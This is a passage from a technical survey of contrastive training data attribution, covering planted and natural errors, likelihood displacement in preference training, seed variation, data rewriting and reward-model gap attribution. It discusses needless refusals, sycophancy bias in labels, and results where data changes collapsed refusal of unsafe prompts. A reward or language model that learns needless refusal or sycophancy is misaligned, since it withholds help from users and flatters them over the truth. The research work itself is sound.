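Ladhak and colleagues then studied naturally occurring errors. Summaries in a *New York Times* dataset often name people whom the article doesn't mention, such as the critic who wrote a theatre review. A model trained on these summaries learns to add names that aren't in the article. It credited one review to Ben Brantley when the reference summary named Peter Marks. The researchers corrected 20 such summaries, ranked the training data, deleted the top examples and retrained the model. They used an automatic name detector to count the people it named who weren't in the articles.

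| Training data | Examples deleted | Summaries with an invented person | Overlap with reference summaries (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 18.05% | 44.54 |
| Cleaned with the name detector itself | 23,000 | 7.14% | 44.94 |
| BM25 | 50,000 | 14.81% | 43.67 |
| TracIn | 50,000 | 17.86% | 41.16 |
| Contrastive Error Attribution | 20,000 | 11.90% | 43.82 |
| Contrastive Error Attribution | 50,000 | 5.24% | 42.51 |

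The TracIn row serves as an informal control. Deleting 50,000 examples chosen by TracIn barely changed the error rate, so the improvement in the last row comes from deleting the right examples. The summaries in the last row also overlap somewhat less with the references, but part of that drop may be harmless because the references themselves contain the unsupported names. For example, the retrained model's summary of the play begins "Review of" and leaves out the critic.

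The second dataset, E2E, pairs structured facts about restaurants with short descriptions, many of which get a fact wrong or leave one out. Starting from five corrected descriptions, Contrastive Error Attribution reduced the model's rate of such errors from 6.08% to 2.76%. TracIn reduced it to 5.08%, and rules that other researchers had written by hand after studying hundreds of samples reduced it to 1.43%. The two attribution methods were much closer at finding the faulty training descriptions. On the precision–recall measure, Contrastive Error Attribution scored 71.6 and TracIn 65.8, compared with 50.5 for a random order. That measure counts every faulty description equally, but some probably damage the model more than others, so a moderate lead in retrieval can produce a larger one after retraining.

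These are the best results in this section for anyone who wants to repair a model. They show that the complete method works on naturally occurring errors. But neither experiment repeats the retraining without the contrast, so the claim that the contrast is mainly responsible for the success is an extrapolation from the London and Belfast example.

### Toxic text

The failure of a one-sided target motivated IF-Guide, a method for training less toxic models. Coalson and colleagues averaged the query gradients of many toxic completions and used the average to score a billion tokens of web text. They deleted the highest-scoring examples and retrained Pythia-160M from scratch. Deleting up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half reduced toxicity by 33%, but it also raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text by 21% and lowered its accuracy on a word-prediction test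 by 13%.

The one-sided ranking was probably choosing the wrong examples, because filtering can reduce toxicity by much more than 10%. When Coalson and colleagues used a toxicity classifier to choose which examples to replace with clean text, the average toxicity of the worst of 25 completions fell from 0.557 to 0.339. The same classifier graded the completions, which makes the result look better than it is. The model can also still learn from toxic text that remains after deletion, but the paper's comparisons suggest that this is only part of the explanation.

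They attributed the problem to common tokens, such as punctuation and "the", which filled the high-scoring documents but have nothing to do with toxicity. To fix this, they used the set-level contrast between toxic and non-toxic completions mentioned earlier. An automatic classifier had sorted the completions into the two groups, and they were not matched word for word.

With the complete IF-Guide method, the same toxicity measure fell to 0.101, while perplexity rose only from 25.84 to 26.77. However, most of the method changed at the same time. IF-Guide scores individual tokens, prioritises documents with many high-scoring tokens, and also selects the tokens next to the high-scoring ones. It then trains the model to make the selected tokens less likely instead of deleting them. The main experiments compare the complete method with other defences, so they can't show how much the subtraction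 contributed.

Coalson and colleagues remark that simply selecting the tokens with the highest contrastive scores was ineffective in preliminary experiments, which suggests that the contrast wasn't enough by itself. The selection worked well enough to use only after they added the document ranking and the neighbouring tokens. IF-Guide is good evidence that a one-sided target can fail on a broad behaviour, but weak evidence that a loosely matched contrast fixes the problem.

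### Deleting a grammatical construction

Sindlinger and colleagues used only naturally occurring text. For each of four grammatical phenomena, they removed the sentences containing it from a corpus, then trained one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered version. Their largest models had 356 million parameters and were trained on 5.6 billion tokens. They used a minimal pair as a query only if the full-corpus model preferred the correct sentence and the filtered-corpus model did not. They treated the removed sentences as the right answers and measured how many appeared in the top ten.

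This design has an advantage over planting errors because retraining confirms that the removed data mattered. When the model was retrained without sentences containing reflexive pronouns ("himself", "herself"), its accuracy on reflexive pairs dropped from 75.0% to 49.9%, which is chance. This shows that the removed sentences had an effect as a group, but it doesn't show that any particular sentence in the group had an effect or that sentences outside it had none.

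The table gives the precision of the contrastive ranking for the largest models. "No curvature" means a cosine between gradients without a Hessian. The last column compares the contrastive ranking with one that uses only the correct sentence, y+.

| Phenomenon and example pair | Queries | No curvature | TrackStar | K-FAC | Contrast against y+ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there": "There are few cars" / "There are all cars" | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% | similar |
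| Question word order: "Which girls ran?" / "Which ran girls?" | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% | similar |
| Negative polarity items: "I'm not playing anymore" / "I'm playing anymore" | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% | contrast much better |
| Reflexives: "The boy hurt himself" / "The boy hurt herself" | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% | contrast much better |

(Negative polarity items are words such as "anymore" and "ever" that usually need a negation or a question nearby.)

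Contrast was necessary for two phenomena and almost unnecessary for the other two. A plausible explanation is that the shared component is sometimes useful. "There are few cars" and "There are all cars" both consist mostly of the construction under study, so a search on the correct sentence alone finds sentences that begin "There are few" or "There are many". The question pair is similar, because questions like "Which girls ran?" are rare in written text and the whole sentence is distinctive. But in "The boy hurt himself", three of the four words concern a boy and an injury. Searching on that sentence alone should find many texts about boys and injuries, and only the comparison with "herself" points the search to the pronoun.

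Sindlinger and colleagues also ranked the data by y− alone, looking for sentences that make the wrong version less likely. This always did worse than ranking by y+ alone. They point out that there is only one correct form but many possible mistakes, so the training data contains little that bears on the specific mistake in y−. For reflexives and polarity items, both rankings were weak, but combining them produced a considerably stronger one.

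#### Where a keyword search won

On reflexives, BM25 found removed sentences 100% of the time, while the best influence method found them 30% of the time. This gap is weak evidence against influence functions because the test almost guarantees BM25's result. Sindlinger and colleagues identified reflexive sentences by looking for the pronouns themselves. Subtracting BM25's score for "The boy hurt herself" from its score for "The boy hurt himself" cancels every word except the two pronouns. The sentences it ranks highly therefore all contain "himself", and every such sentence counts as correct.

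The results for polarity items support this explanation. The researchers selected those sentences by keyword too, yet BM25 did worse than the influence methods. The example pair differs only in "not", so after subtraction BM25 searches for sentences containing "not", most of which have no polarity item.

BM25 performs about as well as K-FAC on question word order, which is harder to understand. BM25 ignores word order, so the two sentences should score equally against every training sentence. The difference would then always be zero, with no basis for ranking. The reported precision may depend on how the software breaks ties.

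For facts, the contrast instead harmed the keyword search. A retrieved sentence counted as correct only if it mentioned both entities, such as Paris and France. The contrast removes "Paris" from the BM25 query and leaves only the names of the two countries. When Sindlinger and colleagues used BM25 with the correct sentence alone, "Paris" stayed in the query and the results improved substantially.

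Influence methods didn't have this problem, but the contrast didn't improve their results either. Precision on facts reached at most 35% for the model trained on general text and 26% for the one trained on Wikipedia, and using the correct sentence alone gave nearly the same ranking. For the Wikipedia model with K-FAC, 66% of the top ten results mentioned only one of the two entities and 19% mentioned both. The wrong answer is one of about 30 candidates, and few training sentences are relevant to why Paris is not in Germany specifically.

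Facts were also a poor test. Removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy by only 3 or 4 percentage points, which suggests that the models could often learn the answer from other data. Only 52 facts for one model and 261 for the other met the requirement that the full model answer correctly and the filtered model answer incorrectly.

#### How far to trust the precision figures

A sentence counted as a miss may still have helped the model. Many of the misses for reflexives resembled "The boy hurt his knee", which contains no reflexive but could teach a model to match a pronoun to "boy". Such partial cues became more common in the larger models, while the share of actual reflexives fell. The 30% figure therefore probably understates relevance.

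Some of the hits, however, may reflect similar wording rather than the grammatical rule being tested. For reflexives, 96% of the removed sentences that K-FAC found contained the same pronoun as the query, and for polarity items the figure was 79%. A method that had found the data behind a general rule about agreement might return "herself" and "themselves" more often for a query about "himself". Precision on reflexives was also only slightly higher for pairs the model had learned from the removed data than for other pairs. If a method finds the same kind of sentence whether or not the model learned from it, similarity to the query probably explains much of the ranking.

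The choice of queries also changes the figures. When the researchers used average log-probability per token, instead of the total, to decide which pairs the model had learned, K-FAC's precision on reflexives rose from 30.3% to 46.2%. On polarity items it fell from 50.9% to 27.5%, but the 27.5% is based on eight pairs. The ranking of the three methods stayed the same.

Each model was trained only once, so random variation between runs could account for some of the smaller differences. In a hand-checked sample, the filter for question word order was right about only 62% of the sentences it selected and missed 38% of those it should have selected.

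### When the contrast helps

In these experiments, the contrast helped most when a small part of the response had the property of interest, such as one wrong month, one place name or one pronoun. When the whole response was distinctive, as with the copied German sentences and the rare question form, y+ alone worked as well or better.

This gives a rough way to predict whether a pair is worth constructing. Suppose the balloon refusal reads "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Nearly every word is part of the refusal, so a search on y+ alone might find other refusals. If three sentences about latex, lung pressure and choking come before the refusal, most of the gradient will concern balloons and medicine, and a closely matched y− should make a large difference. None of these four studies tested this prediction on refusals, sycophancy or honesty.

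The tests also favour the contrast in ways that real investigations won't. Someone who plants "January" in place of "August" knows the correct translation, so y− is perfect. The identical substitution also appears in hundreds or thousands of training examples, whereas a habit of refusing harmless requests may come from many dissimilar examples that each contribute a little. In several tests, the word that separates y+ from y− also marks the right training examples, so it is hard to tell whether the method has found the cause or only the word. The independent translations raised precision only from 0.503 to 0.584, but that result may be a better guide to what an ordinary pair achieves than the 0.987 from a perfect pair.

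## Reading a gap score and testing it

In the experiments with planted errors, the researchers knew which training examples were responsible. Someone investigating a real model doesn't know this and has to judge from the scores what an example did and whether the ranking is worth acting on.

### Three changes behind one score

You can't tell from a wider gap which log-probability moved. Suppose the balloon refusal starts with a log-probability of −20 and the instructions with −22, and a change to the training data widens the gap from 2 to 4. Here are three ways that could happen.

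| Change | Refusal | Instructions | Gap | Effect on the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | −20 | −22 | 2 | |
| Refusal became likelier | −18 | −22 | 4 | Refusal 7.4 times likelier |
| Instructions became less likely | −20 | −24 | 4 | Instructions 7.4 times less likely |
| Both became less likely | −23 | −27 | 4 | Refusal 20 times and instructions 148 times less likely |

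In all three cases, the odds of this refusal against these instructions rise from 7.4 to 1 to about 55 to 1, but the data responsible could be quite different. Refusals of similar requests would probably make the balloon refusal more likely. A text that describes another way to inflate a balloon could make this set of instructions less likely without affecting refusals. Data that trained the model to ask what the balloon is for would make both responses less likely.

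The difference matters to an analyst who wants fewer needless refusals and plans to delete the examples with the highest gap scores. Deleting the data behind the last row would make this refusal 20 times as likely as it is now. The scores for y+ and y− are therefore worth listing beside the gap score for every example that someone is going to read or delete. A gap score of 2 can be 2 − 0, 0 − (−2), −3 − (−5), or 5 − 3, where both responses gained.

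Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics in activation patching, because each takes little work. For training data, it also helps to compute the example's influence on the log-probability of unrelated, ordinary text. If that influence is strongly negative, the example may have widened the gap by making the model worse in general.

### When the output stays the same

If a model has only three possible replies to the balloon question, it might refuse with probability 0.30, give instructions with probability 0.10 and ask a question back with probability 0.60. The gap between refusing and instructing is then log 3, or 1.10. A change to the training data might shift probability from both of these replies to the question, making the three probabilities 0.10, 0.01 and 0.89. The gap grows to log 10, or 2.30, even though the model refuses only a third as often as before.

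With full-length responses, both completions may be too improbable ever to appear in practice, so the gap could double without changing any reply that users see. Using such a pair to explain behaviour assumes that the probabilities of other refusals change along with that of the refusal in the pair.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) offers some support for that assumption. It reports that after one training step on a single preference pair, versions of the preferred response with synonyms or different punctuation also became more likely, while unrelated responses hardly changed. These were light edits, however, and a refusal with a different opening and a different reason might not become more likely. The direct check is to sample a few hundred replies before and after a change to the data and count the refusals.

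### Likelihood displacement

Preference training often widens the gap while lowering both log-probabilities. DPO's loss on a pair falls whenever the gap widens, whatever happens to the two log-probabilities separately. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, define likelihood displacement as the case where training reduces the loss but

average log p(y+ | x) after training < average log p(y+ | x) before training

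with the average taken over the preference dataset. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as y+, for example because they mean the same thing. If the gains go to much worse responses, such as ones with the opposite meaning, they call it catastrophic.

In their simplest experiment, each prompt contained a statement that the model accepted or rejected with one token. They first fine-tuned each model to give the preferred token, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows some of the results, averaged over ten prompts.

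| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a space before it, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", but also "yes", "Yeah" |

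The second number in each row is the preferred token's lowest probability during training. When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the lost probability went to harmless variants of the preferred token, but when they meant nearly the same thing, some of it went to the opposite answer.

A toy model helps explain this. Suppose the logits are the dot products of token vectors with the model's final internal state, and each vector has a single coordinate that runs from negative to positive answers, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at 1. Favouring "No" over "Never" then means moving the internal state in the direction (−1) − (−2) = 1, toward "Yes". A move of 2 changes the logits by −2 for "No", −4 for "Never" and +2 for "Yes". If the probabilities start at 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, they end at about 0.13, 0.001 and 0.86. The logit gap between "No" and "Never" has widened by exactly 2, but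 "Yes" is now the most likely answer. Real training also updates the token vectors, which raises the logit of "No" directly, but Razin and colleagues prove that which other tokens gain depends on the dot product of their vectors with the direction from "Never" to "No".

### The role of similarity

The general condition follows from the gradients. Write g+ and g− for the gradients of log p(y+ | x) and log p(y− | x). A small step of plain gradient descent on one pair moves the parameters along g+ − g−, so to first order the changes are proportional to

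log p(y+): g+ · (g+ − g−) = |g+|² − g+ · g−

log p(y−): g− · (g+ − g−) = g+ · g− − |g−|²

gap: |g+ − g−|²

Training on the gap always widens it, but y+ loses probability whenever g+ · g− exceeds |g+|². This requires the gradients to point in similar directions and g− to be longer than g+. If g+ has length 5, g− has length 10, and their cosine is 0.8, the dot product is 40. The change is then 25 − 40 = −15 for y+ and 40 − 100 = −60 for y−, so the gap grows by 45. The component the gradients share, which is useful to cancel in attribution, therefore also lowers the probability of y+ when a model trains on the gap.

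Razin and colleagues arrive at a score of the same form that requires no gradients. Let s+ be the sum of the model's hidden states at the positions where it predicts the tokens of y+, and s− the same for y−. Their centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

CHES = s+ · s− − |s+|²

and a high value predicts displacement. To test it, they trained models on groups of 512 preference pairs with different CHES scores. The higher a group's scores, the more log-probability its preferred responses lost, without exception on their main dataset, and in the lowest-scoring groups the preferred responses gained. Counting the edits that turn one response into the other did not predict displacement. Similar wording is thus a poor guide to the risk.

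Preference datasets contain many similar pairs. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found pairs in the UltraFeedback dataset such as "Female." preferred over "Female." On that dataset's test set, g+ · g− was positive for 71.4% of pairs. For 81.7%, g+ · g− − |g−|² was negative, so by the formulas above a step on one of those pairs would lower the probability of y−. As a remedy, they multiply the y− term in the loss by a factor slightly below 1, which raises the probability of y+ but narrows the gap somewhat.

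#### Refusals that made a model refuse less

The most worrying result in *Unintentional Unalignment* is that training a model to refuse unsafe prompts can make it refuse less often. Razin and colleagues had two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each write two responses to a set of unsafe prompts. They labelled refusals as preferred over other responses and used a reward model to break ties, so a compliant response was never preferred over a refusal. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts.

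Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores prevented the drop. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning term that directly raises the probability of the preferred response also prevented it, though refusal rates ended up lower than with filtering. The gap between two refusals measures a preference about how to refuse, and it can widen while the model stops refusing. Only the gap between a refusal and a compliant answer is evidence about whether the model refuses, and even that gap can widen for reasons other than the model becoming more likely to refuse.

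#### Pushing down an unlikely response

Ren and Sutherland (2024) offer another explanation in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They split the effect of one training step on a response into three factors: the model's current probabilities, the similarity between the training example and the response as measured by the model's gradients, and the push from the loss. DPO's loss pushes against y−, and they show that this push can have unintended harmful effects.

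When a step of size η lowers log p(y−) at one token position, the logit of every other token v rises by η p(v), so the most likely of these tokens gains most. For example, if the probabilities are 0.90 for token A, 0.09 for B and 0.01 for y−, and η is 2, the logits change by +1.80, +0.18 and −1.98, and the new probabilities are about 0.980, 0.019 and 0.0003. B loses nearly four fifths of its probability even though the step was aimed only at y−. If B is the preferred token, the simultaneous update in its favour must first offset that loss. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect and find that it is worst when y− is already improbable.

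They argue that responses sampled from the model itself should cause less trouble, because a model rarely samples something it considers very unlikely. That may be right for the squeezing effect, but the pairs in the refusal experiment came from the models themselves and the refusal rates still collapsed. The two explanations cover different cases, since two near-identical refusals can both be probable, and a very improbable y− need not resemble y+.

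Later papers have studied both. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the fall of y+ from similarity, and its training curves show the preferred response gaining slowly before it declines, so a short test run could miss the decline. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) studies models that process images and text, and attributes the problem to rejected responses that are too easy to tell apart from the preferred ones. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats displacement and squeezing as one phenomenon and traces it to pushes against y− along high-curvature directions. In September 2026, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still described displacement as a critical issue for methods of this kind.

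All of this evidence comes from training on comparisons. Ren and Sutherland report that the probability of y+ rarely falls during ordinary fine-tuning, where the loss only pushes the probability of responses up. A training text can still lower the probability of both completions in a pair by raising that of something else, but there is no reason to expect this to happen as often as in DPO.

### Control tests

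Even when the analyst looks at both parts of the score, a ranking can reflect something other than the property they named. Some training examples score high for almost any query, and the analyst can find them by comparing the ranking with those for random pairs. For the balloon case, the analyst might write 100 pairs that have nothing to do with refusing, such as two equally helpful answers to a cooking question, with about the same lengths and formats as the real pair. Dividing each pair's query gradient by its norm makes the scores comparable. If a training example scores 2.0 on the real pair, and its scores on the random pairs average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, its score on the real pair is more than six standard deviations above that average. An example that scores 2.5 on the real pair ranks higher, but it does not stand out if its scores on the random pairs have a standard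 deviation of 2.0.

With several real pairs, the analyst can also swap the labels y+ and y− at random within each pair and recompute the average score. If there are ten pairs and a training example scores above zero on all of them, only the original labeling, out of 1,024 possible ones, gives an average that high. But in a training set of five million examples, nearly 5,000 would pass this test by luck if the signs of their scores were random. The test also does not detect a bias that all the pairs share, such as refusals that are always shorter than the answers.

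Paraphrasing both completions checks whether the ranking depends on their wording. The analyst rewrites the refusal and the instructions without changing the property being measured, then compares the two lists of top examples. If each list contains 100 of the 1,280 training examples, about eight would appear in both by chance. An overlap of 70 would be reassuring, while an overlap of 15 would mean that the ranking depends mostly on particular phrases.

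The analyst should also compare the ranking with BM25's rankings for both y+ alone and the contrast, since subtraction can remove words that a keyword search needs. The most informative training examples are those with a high gap score and a low BM25 score. If none of them relate to refusing, the gradients have probably added little.

### Retraining and random variation

None of these controls shows that the top examples caused anything. To test this, the analyst has to retrain the model without them, then measure the gap again and the rate of refusals in sampled replies. For comparison, the analyst also retrains the model without an equal number of random examples, and separately without an equal number of BM25's top results.

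A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as a new model's initial weights and the order of the data. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues stress in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that two runs on identical data generally produce different models, so the effect of deleting an example is a shift in a distribution of models. Fixing the seed doesn't solve this problem, because removing even a few examples changes which batch each later example falls into, and a small change can lead training to very different parameters. The researchers found that influence functions predicted the shift across runs better than the outcome with a fixed seed. It is therefore better to train several models on each version of the data and compare the averages.

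How many runs this takes depends on how much the measurement varies between seeds. Let σ+ and σ− be the standard deviations of log p(y+ | x) and log p(y− | x) across seeds, and ρ their correlation. Then

Var(gap) = σ+² + σ−² − 2ρσ+σ−

If both standard deviations equal σ, the variance of the gap is 2σ²(1 − ρ) and its standard deviation is σ√(2(1 − ρ)). That is smaller than σ only if ρ > 0.5. With standard deviations of 2 and a correlation of 0.9, the gap has a standard deviation of about 0.89. With a correlation of 0 it would be 2.83, so subtracting would add noise.

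Measuring the gap instead of a single log-probability can save a lot of computation. Suppose deleting the top examples lowers either measurement by 1, and the analyst wants that difference to be twice its standard error. With n runs on each version of the data, the standard error is the standard deviation times √(2/n). A gap with a standard deviation of 0.89 then needs 7 runs per version, while a single log-probability with a standard deviation of 2 needs 32.

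The log-probabilities of closely matched sentences should be highly correlated across training runs, because a run that happens to produce a model with better English or more knowledge of balloons raises both. But if the completions are competing one-word answers, such as "Yes" and "No", and the model puts nearly all its probability on those two, a run that raises one lowers the other. The correlation is then negative, and the gap varies more than either log-probability. The analyst can estimate the correlation from a few models trained on the full data before deciding what to measure.

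### Reweighting and rewriting

Retraining without the top-ranked examples often changes a model little, even when the ranking looks sensible. Ladhak and colleagues did reduce invented names by deleting data, but Rosser and Lee reported in a July 2026 post that removing the highest-scoring fine-tuning examples for various behaviours had little effect on any of them except refusal. A null result could mean that the ranking is wrong, or that deleting examples is a weak way to change a model because the remaining data trains the same behaviour.

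Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tried to separate these possibilities. They studied abstention, where a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. Their measurement function was the average log-probability per token of abstentions on 300 held-out questions. They ranked 64,000 fine-tuning examples with EK-FAC and took the top 1,600, which should favour abstention, and the bottom 1,600, which should work against it. They then retrained four models after deleting these examples, doubling their weight, or keeping the prompts and replacing the responses with either abstentions or statements of willingness to comply.

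Deleting and doubling had small, unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and other weights produced no consistent pattern. Rewriting the responses as abstentions worked much better. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions on which the models abstained.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Top-ranked rewritten | Bottom-ranked rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
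| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Adding 1,600 abstentions anywhere would probably teach some abstention, so the important comparison is with random examples. Rewriting the selected examples increased abstention more than rewriting random ones in every model, and rewriting more of them generally increased the effect. The rewriting also made the models abstain more often on questions they should have answered. For OLMo2-7B, the share of abstentions that were appropriate fell from 77% to 71% with the top-ranked examples and 68% with the bottom-ranked ones.

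Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in OLMo2-7B. The model trained on the original data had a safety score of 79.2 on harmful prompts from the WildJailbreak benchmark.

| Intervention | Top-ranked | Bottom-ranked | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite as refusals | 88.0 | 83.1 | 79.5 |
| Rewrite as compliance | 33.4 | 47.1 | 34.6 |
| Double the weight | 77.9 | 78.4 | 79.3 |
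| Delete | 78.4 | 78.4 | 76.3 |

Rewriting again changed the model's behavior far more than reweighting did. But rewriting random examples to show compliance did almost as much damage as rewriting the top-ranked ones, so on this benchmark the new text mattered more than which examples were rewritten. The choice of examples did matter on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, where the scores were 41.6 for the top-ranked examples and 63.1 for random ones.

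The influence formula helps explain the difference in strength between deletion and rewriting. Deleting an example z changes the measurement function by about −I(z)/N, so replacing it with a rewritten version z′ should change it by about [I(z′) − I(z)]/N. If the original scores −0.5 and the rewritten version scores 3, deletion raises the function by about 0.5/N and rewriting raises it by about 3.5/N, seven times as much. When Luo and colleagues scored the abstentions they had written, the scores of the bottom-ranked examples went from negative to positive and shifted the most, which fits the larger effect of rewriting those examples in three of the four models.

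A rewriting experiment can't confirm the original score, because the score predicts what happens when the original response gets more or less weight, and Luo and colleagues say that rewriting is a different intervention. In their data, rewriting responses at both ends of the ranking as abstentions increased abstention, so the result doesn't check the score's sign either. A successful rewrite shows that the selected prompts are good places to teach the behaviour. Testing whether the original responses taught it requires deleting or reweighting them, over enough seeds to detect a small effect. Luo and colleagues kept the order of the data fixed, so some of the small and inconsistent effects of deletion might look different with another order.

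The study's target was also one-sided. Examples at both ends of the ranking tended to involve unanswerable questions, some paired with an abstention and others with a confidently invented answer. This is roughly what we would expect if the subject of the question dominates the query gradient. The study did not try measuring the gap between an abstention and an invented answer. Doing so might pick out the examples from which the model learned to choose between them, and reweighting those examples might have a clearer effect.

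## Attributing a reward model's preferences

If a reward model scores the balloon refusal above the instructions, any language model trained with it will tend to refuse needlessly. An analyst can trace the reward model's preference to training data by using the difference between the two completions' rewards as the measurement function.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its free offset

Most reward models learn from preference pairs through the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking items from paired comparisons. The probability that a judge prefers y+ to y− is

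P(y+ beats y−) = σ(r(x, y+) − r(x, y−)) = σ(Δ)

where r(x, y) is the reward, the model's score for response y, and Δ is the reward gap. If the refusal has a reward of 3 and the instructions have a reward of 1, the gap is 2 and the model expects judges to prefer the refusal 88% of the time. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(Δ) over the preference pairs, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on reward differences.

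Now add any function of the prompt, c(x), to every reward:

[r(x, y+) + c(x)] − [r(x, y−) + c(x)] = Δ

Adding c changes neither the predictions nor the loss. If c is 100 for the balloon question, the rewards become 103 and 101, and the refusal's predicted chance of winning is still 88%. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt therefore determine only reward gaps. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the same point about adding a constant to every score.

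The last layer of a typical reward model computes r = w·h + b, where h is the model's internal state at the end of the response. Because b is added to the rewards of both completions, the gradient of their reward gap Δ with respect to b is 1 − 1 = 0 for every training pair. The preference data therefore never changes b, even though b is part of every raw reward. The data does change other parameters, and fitting the gaps can shift all the rewards for a prompt as a side effect.

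Raising the reward of every answer to a prompt by the same amount doesn't change any of a reward model's decisions. A language model's log-probabilities can't all shift this way, because the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to 1. A one-sided target is therefore partly arbitrary for a reward model, whereas for a language model it is hard to interpret. For example, a training pair could get a high score for the refusal's raw reward by raising the reward of every answer to the balloon question. The gap between the two rewards removes this effect, and its scale has a fixed meaning because σ converts it to a probability.

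### Reward gap or validation loss

Studies of reward models have mostly used the loss on a set of validation pairs as the measurement function. The derivative of log σ(Δ) is σ(−Δ), so

∇[−log σ(Δ)] = −σ(−Δ)∇Δ

For one validation pair, a training example's score for the loss is its score for the gap Δ times −σ(−Δ). The minus sign reverses the ranking, since a wider gap means a lower loss. The factor σ(−Δ) is the probability the model assigns to the wrong order. It is about 0.018 when Δ is 4, 0.5 when Δ is 0 and 0.88 when Δ is −2. In a sum of losses over many pairs, the gap score for a pair at −2 thus gets 49 times the weight of one for a pair at 4. Dai and colleagues' loss weights grammatical pairs in the same way.

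Because the loss gives less weight to pairs with larger reward gaps, it is a good target for repairing a reward model but a poor one for explaining a strong preference. Suppose an analyst collects 100 pairs in which y+ is a needless refusal, and the gap is 4 on 95 of them and −2 on the other five. The five exceptions have a total weight of 4.4 and the 95 typical pairs have 1.7, so a loss-based ranking mostly explains the exceptions. The average gap weights all 100 pairs equally.

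The loss also depends on which response the analyst labels y+. Swapping the labels only reverses the sign of a gap score, but it changes the loss's weight on a pair with a gap of 4 from 0.018 to 0.982. A single mislabelled validation pair can therefore badly distort the results, because it gets nearly the maximum weight if the model correctly scores the other response much higher.

### When the training example is also a pair

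Write Δ_z for the reward gap on a training pair z, with the chosen response first. The gradient of its loss is −σ(−Δ_z)∇Δ_z. Putting this into the influence formula cancels the two minus signs:

I_Δ(z) = σ(−Δ_z) K, where K = ∇Δᵀ H⁻¹ ∇Δ_z

K is an inner product of two reward-gap gradients, so both the training side and the measurement side now involve a subtraction. If a training pair compares two guides to party decorations, the knowledge of balloons that both guides require largely cancels, leaving whatever distinguishes the guide the judge preferred from the other one.

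The weight σ(−Δ_z) is largest for training pairs that the model still gets wrong. A closely related pair with K = 3 and a gap of 4 scores only 0.05, while a loosely related pair with K = 1 and a gap of −2 scores 0.88. This helps find bad labels but is less useful for finding the source of a well-learned preference, because deleting any one of the pairs that together produced it would change little. Using K alone, or computing the scores at an earlier checkpoint, ranks those pairs higher.

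Flipping a training label swaps the two responses. The pair's reward gap becomes −Δ_z, the gap's gradient changes sign, and the pair's score becomes −σ(Δ_z)K. Since σ(Δ_z) + σ(−Δ_z) = 1, the flip changes the score by exactly −K, whatever the value of Δ_z. Deleting the pair removes only σ(−Δ_z)K. The table compares the estimated effects on the target gap in a dataset of N pairs.

| Reward gap on the training pair | Deleting it | Flipping its label | Ratio |
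|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.018K/N | −K/N | 56 |
| 0 | −0.5K/N | −K/N | 2 |
| −2 | −0.88K/N | −K/N | 1.1 |

Ranking by K is therefore better for choosing which labels to flip, and ranking by the influence score is better for choosing which pairs to delete. Both columns extrapolate from small changes in weight, but flipping a pair the model has learned well is a large change.

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) derive the same relation in another form: the gradient of the flipped loss is −e^(Δ_z) times the original gradient. Their method for reweighting preference data assigns some pairs negative weights. They implement these by swapping the responses and using the weight's absolute value, which they call a heuristic. For a pair with a gap of 3, the swap produces a gradient about 20 times as large as the negative weight would.

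### Searching for biased labels

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, used influence scores to look for labelers' biases toward long or sycophantic responses. For each bias, they took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human judgments about chatbot responses. They flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer response in one experiment, and 4.17% to favour the response that two language models had rated more sycophantic in the other. They then trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B and checked whether the scores could find the flipped pairs.

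They used the validation loss as their target and directed the search by choosing the validation pairs. The Concise set contained 2,629 pairs in which people had preferred the shorter response, and the Less Sycophantic set contained 171 pairs in which they had preferred the less sycophantic one. A training pair that raises the loss on the Concise set makes the reward model less inclined to favor good short answers, so the pair's label is suspect.

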